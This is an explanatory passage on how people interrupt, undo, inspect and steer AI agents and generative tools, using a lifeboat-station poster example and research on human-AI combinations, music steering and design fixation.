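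A user may not be able to interrupt an agent in time. If the agent acts every five seconds and she needs 20 seconds to realise that it is changing the wrong file, it will have taken four more actions before she presses stop. Stopping it then leaves some files following the new design and others the old one, which could be worse than letting the agent finish.

Whether the user can undo the damage depends on the action. She can restore an edited file from a saved copy, but she can't unsend an email. If an agent planning the coastal search sends the crews a wrong departure time, a correction may reach them too late. It is therefore sensible for the agent to get the user's approval before it sends, pays for or permanently deletes something, and for the user to review changes to saved files afterwards. Even when she can reverse every change, she has to know how far back to go. If the agent took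 ten actions after one request, undoing all of them also removes the correct work, while undoing only the last may leave the cause of the problem in place.

People who know the subject seem to recover better when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a model rated each user's expertise in the task, whether it was programming or something else, such as accounting. When sessions ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 4 per cent of beginners' sessions and 15 per cent of experts' still ended in success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests. Beginners gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of these troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

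The comparison accounted for the kind of work and its estimated value, but the ratings are partly circular. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it based expertise partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. It could therefore rate someone as an expert because their corrections happened to work. A fairer test would measure what people know before the session, give them all the same failing agent, and count how many repair the result.

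## Inspecting and steering creative work

A programmer can test whether code works, but there is no such test for whether a poster is good. Designers may disagree about it, and a designer may change her own mind within a day. People still find and correct faults in creative work, but only some of those faults can be checked against a standard.

### Four kinds of fault

Suppose the planner volunteers to make a poster for the lifeboat station's open day. In the brief, the station manager asks for an A3 poster aimed at families, with the date (Saturday 12 June), a picture of the station's orange lifeboat at sea, and a blank strip along the bottom for a sponsor's logo. The planner types a description, or *prompt*, into an image generator, a program that makes pictures from text. The poster could have four kinds of fault.

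| Fault | On the poster | How she can check |
|---|---|---|
| A factual or technical mistake | It says Sunday 12 June | Against a calendar |
| A departure from the brief | The waves run to the bottom edge, leaving no strip for the logo | Against the brief |
| A result she doesn't want | Everything is there, but the picture feels gloomy | Only by looking at it and deciding |
| Unwanted likeness to existing work | The boat and wave closely resemble another charity's poster | Partly, with an image search |

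Anyone with a calendar and the brief could find the first two faults. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, make a similar distinction between the second and the third. An image generator may produce photorealistic pictures that omit details the user requested, or pictures that include every detail but lack the quality the user wanted. The distinction is less clear when the brief uses a phrase like "aimed at families", because people can disagree about whether a stormy sea suits families.

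Checking whether a poster is too similar to an existing one requires finding the existing poster and judging how much resemblance is too much. An image search might find the other charity's poster, but finding nothing doesn't prove that no such poster exists. Resemblance takes judgment because any two posters of an orange boat on a blue sea will have something in common. Terry and colleagues mention that the programming assistant Copilot can block suggestions that match public code. Matching is harder to apply to pictures, because a picture can copy a composition without repeating any part of it exactly.

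The planner may change her mind when she sees the output. Suppose she asked for a photograph and the generator made the boat look like a coloured-paper cutout. She might like this better. She could change the brief if it were her own, but here she has to ask the manager. The wrong date is still an error, even if she likes the picture.

This limits what experiments can measure. Researchers can put a wrong date on a poster or leave out the logo strip, then count how many people reject it. But they can judge whether a picture is too gloomy only by the maker's opinion, which may have changed on seeing the picture.

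### Deciding and creating with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The analysis separated decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

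| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, all tasks | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people on average, but using whichever of the two did better alone would have worked better still. Creation tasks look like an exception, though only 34 of the 370 results came from them and the interval includes zero. The evidence supports a difference between the two kinds of task (p = 0.006), but it doesn't establish that people and AI create better together than either does alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a later review, overstates the creation results by calling them "unambiguously positive".

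The overall loss also appears in studies of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, restricting it to generative AI and pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone in the 171 results that allowed that comparison (g = −0.35). The loss had seemed to be fading because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

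The update doesn't discuss whether creation tasks still had an advantage in that second comparison, so the 2024 contrast is still unconfirmed. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

The update also links explanations from the AI to larger gains over people working alone, a link the 2024 analysis did not find. This is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors, because people may simply have agreed more often with an accurate AI, as in the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised. Studies that included explanations may also have differed in other ways.

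### Choosing and revising

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks went better because they combine inspiration with routine work. The planner might decide to show the boat from a child's height and let the generator fill in the waves. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person then had to choose between them.

Choosing from several drafts also has a statistical advantage over accepting or rejecting a single one. Suppose each picture has a 30 per cent chance of being one the planner would use. With four independent pictures, the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

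Her mistakes may also matter less. Picking the second-best of four good posters will hardly affect the open day, whereas sending the wrong vehicle could delay a search. She can also keep the boat and have the generator redraw only the sea, while in the vehicle task she couldn't keep just the good half of Plan A.

This is a plausible account, but the meta-analysis didn't test it. Only three of its experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average result (g = 0.22) had an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The update found better results where people and AI divided the work, but presents this as a lead for future experiments.

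Choosing and revising may also have contributed little to the advantage of creation tasks. Across all tasks in the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when it was better (g = −0.54). The researchers analysed ability and type of task separately, so if the AI systems of 2020 to 2023 were weak at creative work, that alone could have produced the advantage, which would then shrink as the systems improved.

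A more basic objection is that the comparison mixes different measures. Suppose judges rate posters from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A g of +0.19 is then a gain of 0.38 points. In a decision task where people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.27 is a loss of 2.7 points. These numbers don't show how large a gain in poster quality would make up for a given loss of accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in the update that standardising results doesn't make speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent for practical decisions. A poster can also be rated highly despite a factual mistake, because a judge who admires the lifeboat may never check the date.

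### Agreeing on the goal, the process and the result

To correct the poster, the planner needs to know more than whether she likes it. Terry and colleagues divide what a user and an AI system have to agree on into three parts:

- *Specification alignment* is agreement on what to make.
- *Process alignment* is agreement on how to make it, including how far the user can see and control the steps.
- *Evaluation alignment* is support for checking and understanding the result.

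They apply this to the version of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, that was available at the time. One command marked the words in a prompt that had most influenced the picture, and another suggested four prompts that would describe a picture the user uploaded. Both could help the planner state what she wanted. A research system called PromptPaint let users blend two prompts, or switch from one to another while the picture was forming.

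Seeing the generator's actual process would probably help her less. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so no stage corresponds to a painter's sketch. Terry and colleagues suggest that designers offer a *surrogate process*, a simpler version of the steps that the user can edit. In their example, a system writes code, translates it into plain instructions, and writes new code from the user's corrections to those instructions. For the poster, this might be a list of layers, where she could edit the sky, the boat and the blank strip separately.

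Terry and colleagues expect people to need less help evaluating pictures than code, since people can look a picture over quickly. A quick look would show the planner that a poster is gloomy, but not that another charity has a very similar one. They also propose linking each word of the prompt to the part of the picture it describes. If "blank strip" had no matching area, the planner would see at once that the picture lacked the strip the brief asked for.

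Inspecting and steering the work is easier if the planner knows what she wants, but she may know only that the result should be cheerful. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), by Subramonyam and colleagues, identifies three gaps between a vague goal and a useful prompt. Roughly, the planner may not know what the generator can do (the capability gap), how to tell it what to do (the instruction gap), or what the result should look like (the intentionality gap). The paper presents a theory based on earlier studies of prompting, so it doesn't show how often each gap causes trouble.

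The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still treats this gulf as a core challenge. One remedy it describes is an interface that lets people manipulate things directly instead of writing prompts. The planner could then drag the boat until the picture looked right, without having to describe its position.

### Controls for making music

*Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (Louie, Coenen and colleagues, 2020) studied people who had played an instrument but had little or no experience of composing. Eleven of them first tried a program that completed short pieces of four-part harmony from a few notes. They could often hear that something was wrong but could not find it. One said it was "actually hard to identify the specific note that is off".

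The researchers then built Cococo, which let users choose which of the four voices to generate and for which part of the piece. Users could also compare several versions and move sliders to make the music happier or sadder, more or less like an example, and more conventional or more surprising.

The last of these sliders changes a setting called *temperature*, T. The model gives every possible note a probability, and the slider in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose only two notes are possible, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. At the middle setting, T = ½, the more likely note's probability rises to 94 per cent (0.64 ÷ 0.68). At the most surprising setting, T = 2, it falls to 67 per cent.

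The slider therefore raises the probability of unlikely notes, but the calculation doesn't account for speed or mood. Some users expected "surprising" to produce shorter, busier notes, but it didn't do so reliably. They learned what to expect partly by pushing the sliders to their limits.

Twenty-one people composed one piece with Cococo and one with a version that lacked these tools, spending 15 minutes on each. On a seven-point scale, they rated Cococo higher for control (5.9 versus 3.5), for being understandable (5.3 versus 3.2) and for letting them express their creative goals (5.5 versus 3.8). They rated the pieces they made with the two versions about equally unique (5.1 versus 5.0).

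Many people built up the music one voice at a time, and some said that hearing each voice separately helped them work out where a problem came from. Cococo made its output easier to inspect by letting people create less at once. This differs from the methods in the vehicle and chatbot experiments, because Cococo gave no reasons for its notes. The planner could also work in steps, approving the boat before she asks for the sea.

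However, these are only users' own reports. Users also tried all the tools together, so we can't tell from their ratings which tools mattered. Louie and colleagues didn't count how many wrong notes people found, and nobody else rated the music. *Expressive Communication* (2021), a later paper on steering music models, argues that researchers should also measure how listeners judge the results.

### Explaining a creative choice

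Some researchers want creative systems to give reasons as well. In *Explainable Computational Creativity* (2022), Llano and colleagues propose that such a system should have mental models, a long-term memory of past work, the ability to argue for its contributions, and a way to show how it produced them. They want two-way communication, so that the planner could object to the stormy sea and the system could defend it or back down. The paper does not test this proposal, and it leaves open what would make an explanation of creative work good or bad.

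A reason can be useful here even if it doesn't describe how the system actually made the work. *Explaining Creative Artifacts* (2020) observes that people can easily understand a creative product even when the process behind it is inscrutable, and proposes having software construct a rationale afterwards. If the rationale for the poster is that a low viewpoint makes the boat look heroic, the planner can try a higher one and see whether she prefers it.

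But an explanation could also spoil the planner's judgment. Families walking past the poster will see only the picture. If she starts to like the dark sky after reading that it represents courage, she has become a worse judge of how it will look to them. She could guard against this by showing the poster, without the explanation, to someone who hasn't seen the brief.

### Getting stuck on an example

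Looking at examples can narrow the range of what people make, an effect designers call *fixation*. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch characters for a kind and intelligent chatbot. The brief included an example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. A third of the participants could use Midjourney for inspiration, a third could use Google's image search, and the rest had neither.

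The researchers counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch. By their estimates, a typical participant repeated about 24 per cent of the features with no help, 33 per cent with image search and 35 per cent with Midjourney. That is about five features with Midjourney, compared with three with no help. The small gap between Midjourney and image search suggests that much of the problem came from looking at pictures while designing, whether or not an AI had made them.

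The paper also concludes that Midjourney led to fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but this evidence is weaker. The intervals for the number and variety of ideas included no effect. Originality fell by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop the researchers call negligible.

The prompts help explain the fixation. Participants typed 117 prompts, of which 44 per cent contained a word from the brief and 57 per cent mentioned a robot or chatbot. The generator returned what they asked for, and 44 per cent of its pictures were humanoid robots similar to the example. The more of the example's features these pictures had, the more of them tended to appear in the participant's next sketch (a correlation of 0.56). This correlation may partly arise because participants who were already thinking of robots both asked for them and drew them.

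Other participants moved away from the original robot but fixated on a different idea. One typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces, all close to Midjourney's pictures. The researchers call this *fixation displacement*. Their main score counts only features of the original robot, so it does not measure this effect.

The planner could have the same problem after pasting the manager's brief into the generator. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest asking for rough, abstract or partial pictures, because an earlier study found that unfinished examples caused less fixation. They didn't test this suggestion with Midjourney. They also used the 2023 version, and newer generators may produce more varied pictures from the same words, though that wouldn't help a user who keeps asking for the same subject, such as robots.

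### When everyone's work looks alike

Generative AI can improve a planner's poster and still make posters in general more alike. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Work by people who had help from generative AI scored higher for creativity than work by people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). Only some of the studies measured diversity, so the diversity figure rests on less evidence.

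In one of those studies, an experiment Doshi and Hauser published in 2024, 293 people took part in a story-writing task using GPT-4. AI made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse. The meta-analysis suggests that this pattern isn't limited to one experiment, although the studies mostly tested systems from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

The originality score that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used shows how this can happen:

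originality = 1 − (other people with the same kind of idea ÷ all other people)

Suppose ten lifeboat stations each make a poster. If two of the posters show a boat on a wave at sunset, each of those two scores 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. If AI leads eight stations to the same picture, each of those eight posters scores 1 − 7/9, or 0.22. All eight might still be better drawn than the posters they replaced.

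None of the eight makers could find this fault by inspecting her own poster or reading the generator's reasons for it. Each would have to see the other posters or learn from the company running the generator how common her idea was. Whether the similarity matters depends on the job. Similar posters may not be a problem for ten stations in ten towns, but ten similar stories probably would be for a publisher choosing among them.

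### Leaving room for surprise

People doing creative work may not want to inspect or control everything. If the planner could predict each picture exactly, the generator would save her some drawing but never give her a new idea. Some designers allow for this with settings such as Cococo's "surprising" and Midjourney's "chaos", which makes pictures more varied.

Terry and colleagues give the example of the program AlphaGo, whose move 37 in one game of Go surprised experts but proved excellent on detailed analysis. Someone who rejected every move she couldn't explain would have rejected that one. The experts could analyse the move because Go has rules and a winner, but the planner has no such test for a strange poster.

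Surprises can also be unwelcome. In the first study by Louie and colleagues, one person wrote a dark, suspenseful opening, and the program's additions made it sound like music for "an upscale restaurant". The notes fitted together, but the piece had lost its sense of climax.

Surprise doesn't quite require opacity, though. The planner can be surprised by a picture and then look up which words and settings produced it. An opaque system doesn't guarantee surprises either, as the people who asked Midjourney for robots found. But inspecting too early could spoil a good surprise. If the generator first listed "paper cut-out, low viewpoint, no sky", she might reject an idea that she would have liked once she saw it.

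So it may make sense for her to look at the picture before reading any reasons, though none of these studies compared the two orders. She should also save any picture she likes before changing it, because the same prompt can produce a different one next time.
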